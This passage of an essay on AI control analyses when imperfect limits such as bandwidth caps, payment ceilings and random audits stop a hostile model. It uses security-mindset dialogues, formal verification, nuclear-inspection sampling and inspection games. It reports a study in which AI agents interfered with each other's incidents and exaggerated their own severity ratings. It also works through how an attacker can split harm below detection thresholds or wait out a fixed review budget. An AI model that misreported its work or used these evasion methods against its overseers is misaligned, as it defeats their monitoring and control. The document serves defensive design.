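Anderson's model leaves out most of what the case for imperfect limits depends on. Paddy wants a list, which he can get with one successful break-in. If he wanted a terabyte of model weights and there were a tight cap on outgoing data, he would need weeks or months to extract them after finding a bug that let him in, and Brian could notice him during that time. Both men also find bugs at random in the model, so it can't settle whether a defender with better tools could find them all first.

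### What the objectors concede about cost

One gap is enough if the attacker has found it and can use it to complete the harm before anybody intervenes. The objection is weaker for a gap that exists only in principle, or one that the attacker must use a thousand times while someone watches the logs. Yudkowsky's own characters acknowledge some of this.

Coral says it can be wise to have extra defences in case the main one fails, so long as they don't make the system harder to understand or give an attacker more to aim at. Her password design relies mainly on hashing, but the filesystem also keeps the password file private in case somebody has secretly broken the hash. She also adds a salt, random data mixed into each password before hashing, to help protect users who chose weak passwords. She could accept a leaky bandwidth cap on the same terms, but she would object if it were the developer's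 main reason for believing that the weights were safe.

Late in the MIRI dialogue, Coral asks Amber to write down the facts on which a system's security depends. Amber first writes that the login system works to keep out attackers. Coral wants something more factual, and arrives at two beliefs, that every password has at least 50 bits of randomness and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. She then breaks the second belief into three assumptions: the system accepts one guess a second on each connection, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and they open fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

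Those figures allow about 780 billion guesses. Fifty bits give about 1.1 quadrillion possible passwords, so the attacker has roughly one chance in 1,400 of guessing a particular one. Everybody knows about the gap in this system, which is that anyone who types the right password gets in. The system is fairly safe because a structural limit slows guessing and the attacker has limited time and connections. Coral's model answer is a work-factor argument of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975.

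The objectors accept arguments that a limit is hard to get round, at least when each difficulty comes down to a fact that someone can check. Some claims about structural limits pass this test. The time it takes to send a terabyte through a one-megabyte-per-second cap follows from the size of the file, assuming the thief can't compress it. The claim that an intruder would need months to find a bug in the cap's code fails the test, because nobody knows how many bugs there are or how well they are hidden.

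Yudkowsky's sequel contains another concession. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that builds drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its boss plans to think about security after the prototype works. Coral considers the project hopeless, and says that nobody can add security to finished software. But she asks whether each day's drones carry little enough of the company's money that it could repay every customer if all of that money vanished. She also asks whether anyone checks paper receipts against the accounts once a day, which would reveal a problem before it was too late. Amber says no. If she had said yes, the company would have been like the manager whose till never holds more than £500, and could have waited to fix some bugs until they turned up.

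The sequel also discusses when a modest improvement is worth the trouble. Coral puts the odds against the drone project at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still be close to zero. For a project with a 15% chance, the same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise the chance to about 47%. By this reasoning, an imperfect limit adds little to a system that is almost certain to fail anyway. The two sides disagree partly about whether present AI systems are that likely to fail, and the arithmetic can't settle that.

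### Whether AI is like computer security

Some researchers who work on giving AI systems good values doubt that the security mindset suits their field. They point out that adversaries in computer security adapt. If a filter blocks 99% of new attacks today, attackers will study it, and it may soon block almost none. They argue that training is different because nobody inside the training process is looking for flaws in the method. If a technique produced a well-behaved model 99% of the time, its success would not lead anyone to look for ways to defeat it. They add that most fields do without the security mindset and that nobody recommends it for raising children.

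This is a reasonable objection to using the security mindset everywhere in AI safety, but it is weaker against applying that mindset to structural limits. Building a network boundary or a permission checker is ordinary security engineering. These limits matter most when training has gone wrong or a human intruder has taken over the model, and in both cases there is an adversary. The critics accept that a bad enough training failure would create one. If they are right that such failures are unlikely, the limits will face fewer attacks from inside, but they will be no better at withstanding them.

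Other sceptics say that the security mindset relies on a biased record, because the news covers break-ins but not the locks that hold. Experts also have a reason to list every conceivable failure. They look foolish if they dismiss a danger that turns out to be real, while hardly anyone remembers a warning about one that never arrived. A long history of breaches therefore doesn't show that most defences fail.

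The record also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Anderson remarked that an American intelligence chief's superiors would probably never hear of successful foreign operations against American targets. Reported breaches may therefore make security look worse or better than it is. The arguments about the kilobyte of input and Paddy's advantage over Brian do not depend on the historical record, so anyone who wants to answer them has to find fault with the arguments themselves.

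### Proving that software has no gap of a given kind

Coral says that if a system has no way to misbehave, it doesn't matter how clever the attacker is. In software, the closest thing to this is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification.

Someone first writes the specification in precise logical terms, such as that the program never writes outside its own memory, whatever input it receives. They also need a mathematical model of the machine that defines what each instruction does. The proof then shows, step by step, that every possible run of the program on that machine meets the specification. Finally, another program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from the ones before.

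A proof can cover inputs that no amount of testing would reach, because it applies to all of them at once. For example, we can prove that doubling any whole number gives an even number without trying each one. Similarly, a proof about Coral's program could rule out all 10¹⁰⁰ bad inputs without finding any of them, provided the specification describes what counts as bad.

Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for almost everyone. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Structural limits depend on components like this. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for every line of code.

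AI has changed this. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because their mistakes do no harm. If a model invents a step that doesn't follow, the proof checker rejects it and the model must try again. The checker is in effect a structural limit on the model. It works regardless of the model's understanding or goals, so a defender could accept a proof even from an untrusted model.

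Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specialises in verification. Claude wrote the proofs about compiled code, the instructions that the processor carries out, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

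РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), a Ukrainian news report, describes how the project worked. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications, then proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4, and a separate program, Rocq, checked them. One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, which explains why ordinary tests had missed it.

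Each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in its proof. The inputs have a maximum size, and the programs run without parallel threads on RISC-V, an open chip design, in a simulated version of Linux. Most large servers use other chips and run many threads at once. A library that can't crash under these conditions may still do the wrong thing. The project showed that AI can produce such proofs in bulk, but it did not produce a verified data centre.

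*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea directly to AI agents. Its system translates each action an agent proposes into a logical formula. A solver program then checks whether the action is consistent with a fixed set of safety rules, and the system blocks it if not. The paper assumes that the model is a superhuman adversary that knows the rules and may split a forbidden act into harmless-looking steps. In tests that included money transfers and a simulated company network, no attack succeeded and the system blocked no legitimate action. The central calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average.

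But the guarantee holds only if, as Wu and colleagues assume, the agent can act only through the checker and can't alter the solver or the rules. They make no claim about physical tampering or side channels, which leak information through things like timing and power use. An attacker who can't beat the logic will try these routes instead. The tests don't measure how hard that would be, because the researchers excluded these routes from the start.

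### What a proof still takes on trust

Verification still requires assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain and works on verifying software for it, describes the aim as reducing what people must trust to a short list they can examine closely. Its own list includes the underlying logic, the program that checks the proofs and the official description of the processor. This is close to what Yudkowsky asks for. A defender can concentrate on whether the items on the list are sound, instead of having to assume that thousands of lines of code contain no mistake.

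The specification is the part most likely to be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They work for a verification company, and report that now that AI has made proofs easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and on what assumptions. Metz argues similarly in *Cyber Defence* that applications may still behave in ways that let attackers in, because designers can't foresee everything real users will do.

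An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much of the difficulty lies in knowing the right rule. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of programs with 21 known logic bugs. A logic bug violates a rule the code should follow, and often nobody has written that rule down. With only the code, the model's best method, reviewing the code as an agent, rediscovered 11 of the bugs. When the researchers also told it the rules, the same method found 20, and another method that used informal proofs went from eight to all 21. The person who writes a specification has to supply those rules, and a valid proof will not cover bugs that break a rule they left out.

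Specifications for structural limits are often simpler. "No more than 86 gigabytes leave this building in a day" is easier to state than "this web browser is secure". But a proof about the network program would cover only the data that passes through it, not data carried out on a storage device in somebody's pocket. The rule would also allow a thief to take 86 gigabytes every day.

A proof about a program holds for a mathematical model of a chip, but the real chip may have faults or run code that nobody approved. Help Net Security also reports that, in a separate round of testing, Anthropic found a flaw in Caliptra, a root of trust, the part of a chip that other components rely on to confirm that their software is genuine. The flaw could have let Caliptra run unverified firmware, the low-level software that controls hardware. Anthropic also found a bug in the part of Linux that decides whether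 small programs are safe to run inside the operating system's core. Both components exist to enforce rules on other software.

In the summer of 2026, a bug in the widely used proof checker Lean briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. This is a problem for accepting proofs from an untrusted model, since a model trying hard to get a proof accepted could succeed by finding such a bug. The usual remedy is redundancy. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the core of Lean in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. This is better than hiding seven keys on one disk, because one programming mistake doesn't defeat every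 version. However, a mistake in the specification would get past all of them.

### Harm through permitted actions

Even a limit with no gaps in its code, hardware or proof may leave a way to do the harm, because an agent must be allowed to do some things to be useful. The invoice assistant can pay real suppliers, and the assistant that summarises interview feedback can write a false summary. If the rule allows an act, the enforcement is working correctly when it lets it through.

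In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) tested this with pairs of AI agents in a simulated security team. Each agent had one incident to resolve before a deadline. The agents competed for a shared slot that both needed, which went to the incident with the higher severity rating. The schedule left enough time for both to finish. The platform let each agent alter any incident in the queue, although the agent's instructions assigned it only its own.

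With no further defence, agents interfered with the other agent's incident in 54 of 120 runs across three models, and in 29 runs the other agent missed a deadline it could have met. Kanchi then added a simple program that refused any action on an incident belonging to the other agent. This made interference impossible, and the missed deadlines stopped too. A second AI model acting as a judge also blocked all interference, but one deadline was still missed.

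In that run, one agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident and took the slot from the other. Agents did this a handful of times under both defences, and neither defence blocked the edits, because each agent was allowed to edit its own incident. The harm was rare here, and most of the benefit of enforcement survived. But these agents were not trying to get round the checks. An agent that was would have reason to use the permitted route much more often, since the other route was closed.

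A stricter rule could forbid an agent to rate its incident above the level that the facts warrant. As Kanchi notes, the program enforcing the rule would have to get the warranted level from somewhere other than the agent. The researcher had fixed the right answer in advance for the simulation, but in a real security team somebody has to judge how serious the incident is, and the limit would depend on that judgement.

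## How an AI system's attack budget is modelled

An attacker's budget consists of the attempts, time, computing power and exposure to detection available for finding and using a gap before somebody stops the attack. Whether one gap is enough depends on this budget. Suppose a red team tests some limits with a hostile model 1,000 times, and the model gets past them once. If the real model could also try 1,000 times with nobody watching, it would have about a 63% chance of getting through. If the developer would shut it down after one failed attempt, its chance would be one in a thousand.

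A control evaluation has to make assumptions about the model's skill, how many attempts the model gets, what it risks with each one, and what ends the contest. The contest might end when the harm is done, when the defender catches the model and switches it off, or when the job finishes and the model has no more chances to act. People who inspect nuclear stores and police arms treaties have dealt with the same questions since the 1960s, and their mathematics applies here with few changes.

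### Success before capture

Suppose each attempt has three possible results. It succeeds unnoticed with probability *s*, and with probability *d* the defender catches the attacker and the contest ends. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed, and the attacker can try again with the same probabilities.

Let *P* be the probability that the attacker succeeds before the defender catches it. The attacker may succeed at once, with probability *s*. Or the first attempt may come to nothing, with probability 1 − *s* − *d*, which leaves the attacker exactly where it started, with the same probability *P* of eventual success. So

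P = s + (1 − s − d)P.

Moving the *P* terms to one side gives P(s + d) = s, and therefore

P = s/(s + d).

The attempts that come to nothing have dropped out of the answer. They make the contest longer, but they don't favour either side.

If *s* is 0.001 and *d* is 0.05, the attacker's chance of success is 0.001/0.051, or about 2%, and the contest lasts about 20 attempts on average. The attacker is caught 50 times for every success on average, so attacking would be worthwhile only if the gain from success were at least 50 times the loss from capture.

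An attacker that became ten times better either at getting through (*s* = 0.01) or at hiding (*d* = 0.005) would raise its chance to about 17% (0.01/0.06 or 0.001/0.006), because the chance depends only on the ratio of *s* to *d*. A defender who starts from the original figures can halve the attacker's chance to about 1% by halving *s* or doubling *d*, whichever is easier.

This changes if the attacker gets only a limited number of attempts. To succeed on attempt *j*, it must first make *j* − 1 attempts that come to nothing, so the probability is (1 − s − d)^(j−1) × s. Adding these up for the first *k* attempts gives

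P = s/(s + d) × [1 − (1 − s − d)^k].

The part in square brackets is the probability that something has ended the contest by attempt *k*.

| Attacker | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.001, d = 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Better at getting through: s = 0.01, d = 0.05 | 1.0% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 16.7% |
| Better at hiding: s = 0.001, d = 0.005 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.5% | 16.7% |
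| Never caught: s = 0.001, d = 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 100% |

With unlimited attempts, the attacker that is better at getting through and the one that is better at hiding are equally dangerous. A cap of ten attempts limits the one that is better at hiding to a 1% chance of success, but the other still has a chance of nearly 8%. A cap on attempts is therefore most useful where detection is poor, and it works even with no detection at all. For example, a bank card with a four-digit PIN locks after three wrong guesses, so a thief who guesses at random has 3 chances in 10,000 of finding the PIN. A small enough budget of tokens or tool calls can limit an AI agent in the same way.

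The formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, but a sensible attacker wouldn't repeat an attempt that had failed. This makes little difference if the attacker is likely to be caught early. Suppose one of 1,000 doors is unlocked and the attacker has a 5% chance of being caught at each locked door. If nobody were watching, an attacker who never repeated a door would be certain to get in eventually. With the 5% risk, its chance is only 2%, the same as if it chose a door at random each time. The defender usually catches it within the first few dozen doors, before it has ruled out enough of them to improve its odds much.

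Failures that give the attacker clues are more dangerous, because *s* then rises with each attempt. The worst case for the defender is an attacker who can practise somewhere else. Paddy, in Anderson's example, tests the army's software on his own machine, where the army can't see him fail. By the time he attacks the real computer, *s* is close to one and he needs only one attempt. The formula should therefore count only attempts the defender has a chance to notice. An AI model that can read its sandbox's source code may be able to do much of its searching by thinking, which sets off no alarm unless somebody monitors the thinking.

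What counts as success also depends on the harm. If a single act completes the harm, an attack succeeds even if it sets off the alarm as it finishes, so *s* has to include attacks that the defender notices too late. Neither *s* nor *d* is easy to estimate for a real system.

### Harm that takes many acts

If each act has a 5% chance of being detected, an attacker who needs only one act escapes detection 95% of the time. The chance of escaping falls to 36% (0.95²⁰) for an attacker who needs 20 acts, and to 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) for one who needs 100. A bank with this detection rate would almost always miss a single fraudulent payment of £50,000. If the same sum were split into a hundred payments of £500, the bank would almost certainly catch at least one, even though its staff were no better at spotting each payment. A ceiling on payments therefore makes a weak detector effective against harm that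 builds up over many acts, but not against harm done in a single act.

The calculation assumes that each act carries an independent risk of detection. Whether that is true depends on where the 5% comes from. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) divides the chance of detection in nuclear inspections into the chance that the inspector picks the item that has been tampered with and the chance that the measurement then reveals the tampering. Suppose the bank's auditors check one payment in 20 at random and always recognise fraud when they look at it. Then the thief faces a new 5% risk with every payment, and 0.6% is correct. But if the auditors check every payment and there is only a 5% chance that they know how to recognise this type of fraud, then missing the first payment means they will miss the other 99 for the same reason. The thief then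 has a 95% chance of escaping, however many payments the theft takes, and using the 0.6% figure would repeat the mistake of the seven keys on one disk.

The attacker can also change the size of each act. Someone who needs 20 acts at a 5% risk of detection each could split them into 200 acts a tenth of the size. If the risk per act falls in proportion, to 0.5%, the chance of escaping detection barely rises, from 36% (0.95²⁰) to 37% (0.995²⁰⁰). If the risk falls by a factor of 100, to 0.05%, the chance rises to 90%. Splitting an attack helps when small acts are disproportionately hard to detect, and they often are, because every detector has a noise level below which it can't distinguish theft from error.

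The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't secretly turn nuclear material into weapons, has to plan for both kinds of theft. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Abrupt diversion means taking that much in a single action, and protracted diversion means taking it in many small amounts between one stocktaking and the next. Inspectors look for abrupt diversion by visiting between stocktakings, and for protracted diversion by comparing the recorded amount of material with the amount that is there.

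Those two figures never match exactly in a plant that processes loose material, because powders stick to pipes and scales have errors. For a plant that reprocesses plutonium, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1%. If 800 kilograms pass through between two stocktakings, that is 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb. A thief who takes 8 kilograms in tiny amounts could hide the loss within the plant's normal errors. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). Sending stolen model weights out within ordinary customer traffic is very similar. In both cases, better measurement makes each small theft riskier. Smaller legitimate flows also help, since 1% of 80 kilograms is only 0.8 kilograms.

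### Checking a hundred items in ten thousand

Often a defender can afford to check only some of what a system does. Suppose there are *N* items, *r* of them are bad, and an inspector checks *n* chosen at random. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways of choosing *n* items from *N*. Of these, C(N − r, n) contain only good items, so the inspector finds at least one bad item with probability

1 − C(N − r, n)/C(N, n).

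This assumes that the inspector recognises a bad item on seeing it. With 10,000 items and 100 checks, the results are as follows.

| Bad items among 10,000 | Chance that 100 checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 300 | 95% |

With one bad item, the formula reduces to *n*/*N*, so randomly checking 100 of the 10,000 items gives a 1% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require checking 9,500. The objection that one gap is enough describes this case, where the attacker needs only one act and *r* = 1. If the attacker needs 300 acts, the same hundred checks will almost certainly find at least one. People who disagree about whether imperfect limits are worth having are sometimes assuming different values of *r*.

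Nuclear inspectors use the formula in the other direction, to work out how many items to check. They start from the amount of material they are worried about and divide it by the average amount in each item to get *r*, rounding up. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary then gives an approximation for the number of checks,

n = N(1 − β^(1/r)),

where β is the chance of missing the theft that the inspectors are prepared to accept. Take a store of 400 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A thief needs four containers to get 8 kilograms. For a 95% chance of detection β is 0.05, and the inspectors have to check 211 of the 400. If each container held 8 kilograms, one would be enough for the thief, and the inspectors would have to check 380.

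The same formula shows how much checking a ceiling on payments saves an auditor. Suppose a company's assistant makes 10,000 payments and a thief wants £50,000. With no ceiling, the thief needs one payment, so the auditor must check 9,500 payments for a 95% chance of finding it. With a £500 ceiling, the thief needs 100 payments, and the approximation gives 296 checks, compared with 294 from the exact formula. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the approximation never gives too few checks in the cases that matter for nuclear safeguards, and never more than three too many. In this example the ceiling cuts the auditor's work by about 97%, provided the honest bills are below £500 anyway.

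Inspectors sometimes aim for a detection probability below 95%. In one example in the IAEA glossary, they check fresh fuel with a 50% chance of detecting an item from which most or all of the material is missing. Those odds would be a poor defence against somebody with nothing to lose, but they may be enough to deter a government that would face sanctions if it were caught.

Nuclear inspectors also have some time after an abrupt theft, because plutonium metal takes about 7 to 10 days to turn into bomb components, and plutonium in used reactor fuel takes one to three months. A check made a few days later can therefore still be useful. An AI agent's actions vary a great deal in how soon their harm becomes irreversible. A bank can sometimes recall a payment the next morning, but nobody can recall an email that the wrong person has read.

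The formula applies only to items on the inspector's list. During the 1990s the IAEA had to strengthen its whole system after nuclear material and activities were discovered at places that some countries had never declared. *Inspection games in arms control* names Iraq and North Korea as the perceived failures of that period. Checking every container in every declared store would not have revealed an undeclared store. For an AI system, the equivalent is an action that never enters the log that the auditor samples. A structural limit can help by forcing every action through one channel that the defender can count, though a gap in the limit may also let actions go uncounted.

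### An attacker who can wait for the inspector to leave

The sampling formula assumes that the bad items stay fixed while the inspector chooses which to examine, but a real violator may watch the inspector and choose when to cheat. Melvin Dresher studied this problem for RAND in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), when governments were discussing how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. He considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) lists later uses of this kind of analysis in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

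In Dresher's game, the violator wants to break the rules once and can count the inspector's visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a full solution. The smallest interesting case has two weeks and one inspection. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is no violation.

In the first week the inspector either uses the inspection or saves it, and the violator either acts or waits. Neither knows what the other is about to do.

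| | Violator waits | Violator acts |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects in week 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector saves the inspection | 0 | −1 |

In the right-hand column, the violation happens in week 1, so the result depends only on whether the inspector is there. In the left-hand column, the result depends on week 2. If the inspector has already used the only inspection, the violator knows it and violates safely in week 2, for a score of −1. If the inspector has saved it, the inspector is certain to come in week 2, so the violator behaves and the score is 0.

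An inspector with a fixed habit always loses. If the visit always comes in week 1, the violator waits, and if it always comes in week 2, the violator acts in week 1. So the inspector has to choose at random. Let *p* be the probability of inspecting in week 1. If the violator waits, the average score is −p. If the violator acts, it is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The violator will choose whichever is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best by making them equal:

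−p = 2p − 1, which gives p = 1/3.

The inspector's average score is then −1/3, compared with −1 for a predictable inspector. A similar calculation shows that the violator should act in week 1 with probability 1/3. If both play this way, the violator gets away with a violation four times in nine and is caught once in nine. In the other four cases the violator never acts, and these cases account for most of the benefit of being unpredictable.

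For *m* inspections in *n* weeks, with the same scores, von Stengel gives the inspector's average loss as

C(n − 1, m)/[C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)].

With one inspection in ten weeks, the loss is 9/11, or 0.82, so a single inspection achieves little. Three inspections reduce the loss to 0.48, and five reduce it to 0.20. One inspection in a hundred weeks poses very little threat to the violator, and the loss is 0.98.

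These figures assume that the violator is penalised if caught. If capture only ends the game, von Stengel shows that the inspector should choose the *m* weeks to inspect at random, with every possible set equally likely, and the violator succeeds with probability 1 − m/n. This is the sampling formula with *r* = 1, so a violator who needs only one act and faces no penalty is as hard to stop in this game as in the last one. With 100 inspections in 10,000 periods, it has a 99% chance of success. It is a little reassuring that watching the inspector gives the violator no advantage over picking a week blindly, as long as the inspector's choice is random.

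A heavier penalty greatly reduces the loss. If being caught costs the violator *b* times what a successful violation would bring, the loss in the two-week game is 1/(b + 2). With *b* = 8 the loss is one tenth, and the inspector should save the inspection nine times out of ten, because it deters the violator only while it is unused.

The inspector can also do better by publicly committing to a probability of inspection each week and letting a device that everyone can check make the draw. Von Stengel, building on earlier work by the game theorist Michael Maschler, shows that the violator's best response is then to obey the rules while any inspections remain and break them once the inspections have run out. In the two-week game with the original scores, undetected violations fall from four in nine to one in three, and no violations are caught. Inspectors value this because even a caught violation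 is bad for them if the treaty was meant to prevent violations. A developer can likewise publish the share of an AI agent's actions that it checks without losing anything, as long as the agent can't predict which ones.

An AI agent could exploit a fixed review budget in the same way as the violator who waits for the last inspection. Suppose that a company's staff examine only the first 100 suspicious actions each day. An agent that can tell when the hundredth has gone through will attack after that. Checking each action with a small fixed probability avoids this, since the checks never run out, though the company can no longer say in advance exactly how much work there will be. Von Stengel suggests something similar for treaties, which could specify an overall frequency of inspection with a public random draw.

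His main result is that when a violator plans several violations with different rewards, the inspector's best schedule depends only on how many weeks and inspections remain. The inspector doesn't need to know how far along the violator is, even when the rewards are very uneven, as for someone stealing material for a bomb who might gain little from the first few thefts and a great deal from the last. With three weeks and one inspection, and the penalty equal to the reward, the inspector should visit in the first week with probability 1/4 whether the violator plans one violation or two. The second violation raises the average loss from 1/2 to 3/4.

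That would be convenient for anyone guarding against an AI model whose plans are unknown, but the result assumes that an inspection always catches a violation that happens at the same time, that the first capture ends the game, and that the penalty for a caught violation is proportional to what the violation would have gained. Von Stengel proves that the result fails without the last condition. A model doesn't meet that condition if it expects the same treatment for a trivial offence as for a serious one. If the penalty is always to be switched off, the model risks no more by attempting the serious offence, and the defender's best schedule may depend on what the model is planning.

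### What an AI system has to spend

To put numbers into any of these calculations, a defender needs some idea of who is attacking. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
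| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| 4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The two highest classes also have things that money can't easily buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The draft SL5 standard is aimed at the fifth class.

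RAND asked experts how likely a single operation from each class would be to carry out various kinds of attack, and warned that the chance is higher with many operations. The leading states can run more than 100 operations of the fourth class in a year. If 100 of them were aimed at one developer, each with a 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The 2% from the formula s/(s + d) looked small because capture ended the contest, but a state that loses one team of hackers can send another.

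An attack budget should count what the next attempt costs, which may be close to nothing. If a flaw in a web browser costs $500,000 to find or buy, a state that already has it can use it against many targets, and RAND points out that one more attack costs the state far less than the full cost of developing the flaw. An attack that uses the flaw therefore doesn't show that the attacker spent at least $500,000 on it.

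An AI agent doesn't fit well into any of the five classes of attacker. By design, attackers in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can, so an attacker with the skill of the third class has at least the money of the second. But an AI agent may have a lot of one resource and none of another.

An AI system usually has little money. The bill-paying assistant can spend only what its payment tool allows, and under a £500 ceiling a single payment is smaller than a hobbyist's whole budget. An agent that trades shares or rents computers for a company might control millions, so the budget depends more on the system's job than on the model.

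Staffing is harder to compare, because an agent has no staff but can do some of their work. How much it can do depends on how much computing it may use. About three words of English make four tokens, so an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens, like the one in Ye and Tan's trial, can read and write about 30,000 words in total. That is little room for the work ten professionals would do over several months. An agent with a budget of billions of tokens might come much closer to matching them. A developer may also run thousands of copies at once, and many of them could make an attempt before anyone reacts to the first.

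Calendar time is a poor measure of how much an AI system can do, because software can work all night and may work much faster than a person. It is still the right measure for the defender, who needs a certain number of minutes or days to notice and respond. In one afternoon, an AI system might do months of human work while the defender works a single shift.

The table leaves out access. RAND puts insiders in the third class with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment. An insider typically has far less money and expertise than a gang, but already has a login, as does an AI agent inside a company. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the five classes to the theft of research secrets, and reports growing concern among security staff at AI companies that coding assistants with broad access might show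 secrets to employees who aren't cleared to see them. An assistant could do this by accident, but a hostile model in the same position would combine an insider's access with the skills of a good outside professional. A defender who prepared separately for dishonest employees and for skilled strangers might not be ready for an attacker with both advantages.

Some attacks need no skill because the defender has been careless. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged several kinds of attack feasible even for the lowest class, including using exposed passwords and exploiting misconfigured systems. An AI agent of any class that finds a password in a file it is allowed to read has a high *s* on its first attempt.

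An AI agent is unusually easy for a defender to watch and limit. A hacker abroad can fail a hundred times from a hundred different addresses, but an agent running on its developer's computers acts through tools that the developer built. The developer can record every call, pick any of them for checking and stop the agent in the middle of a task. It also decides how many tokens, tool calls and hours the agent gets, so it can come close to setting *k*, the number of attempts, directly instead of guessing it. This advantage lasts only while the model stays on those computers. A copy of the weights running on somebody else's machines has whatever budget its new owner gives it, and it can practise there any number of times.

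## What it costs to find a gap and how AI progress changes that

An attacker's budget matters only relative to the time and money needed to find a gap. Most people who defend imperfect limits agree with their critics that gaps exist, but the two sides disagree about whether a capable AI system would need years and a lot of money to find one or could do it in an afternoon. AI progress will probably make gaps quicker and less expensive to find, because the tools that help programmers find flaws also help attackers.

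### How long a margin lasts

Suppose the cheapest gap in a limit costs C to find and use, and the attacker can spend B, which is less. The limit then has a margin of C/B. If progress halves the cost every *h* months, the cost after *t* months is C × 2^(−t/h), and it falls to B when

t = h × log₂(C/B).

If finding a gap costs 1,000 times an attacker's budget, the cost has to halve about ten times (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10) before the attacker can afford it. That takes about 60 months if the cost halves every six months, and about 30 if it halves every three.

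| Margin today | Cost halves every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 100 times | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1,000 times | 30 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 1,000,000 times | 60 months | 120 months | 239 months |

If the cost of defeating a limit halves every six months, making the limit ten times as expensive to defeat adds only about 20 months of protection, however large the margin was before. A defender who expects 60 months gets about 40 if the true cost is a tenth of the estimate, and 30 if the cost halves twice as fast as expected. Defenders therefore need to know the halving time *h* at least as well as they know the current cost C.

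The attacker's budget may grow as well. If the cost halves every six months and the budget doubles every year, the margin shrinks eightfold in a year, and a thousandfold margin lasts about 40 months instead of 60.

This matters little to a defender who can easily raise C. One more letter in a password multiplies the possible guesses by 26, which gives the defender another 28 months at *h* = 6. The owner of a network filter has no equivalent step and can only look for gaps and close them, without knowing how many are left.

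### Sudden drops in cost

The formula assumes that the cost falls smoothly, but real costs can fall in jumps. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only while nobody can factor a very large number into the two primes that multiply to make it. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 on 19 September, both with the help of AI coding agents.

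The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, and ran it on idle machines. The cost of factoring had probably been falling for years as chips improved, but the factoring record did not reflect this until somebody got an agent to do the tedious programming. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. Owners of those keys can at least switch to longer ones.

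An estimate of how hard it is to find a gap can also rest on an unproved assumption that turns out to be false. Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that many problems are impractically slow to solve, but according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the hypothesis was shown to be false in October 2026.

### Caps on traffic between AI chips

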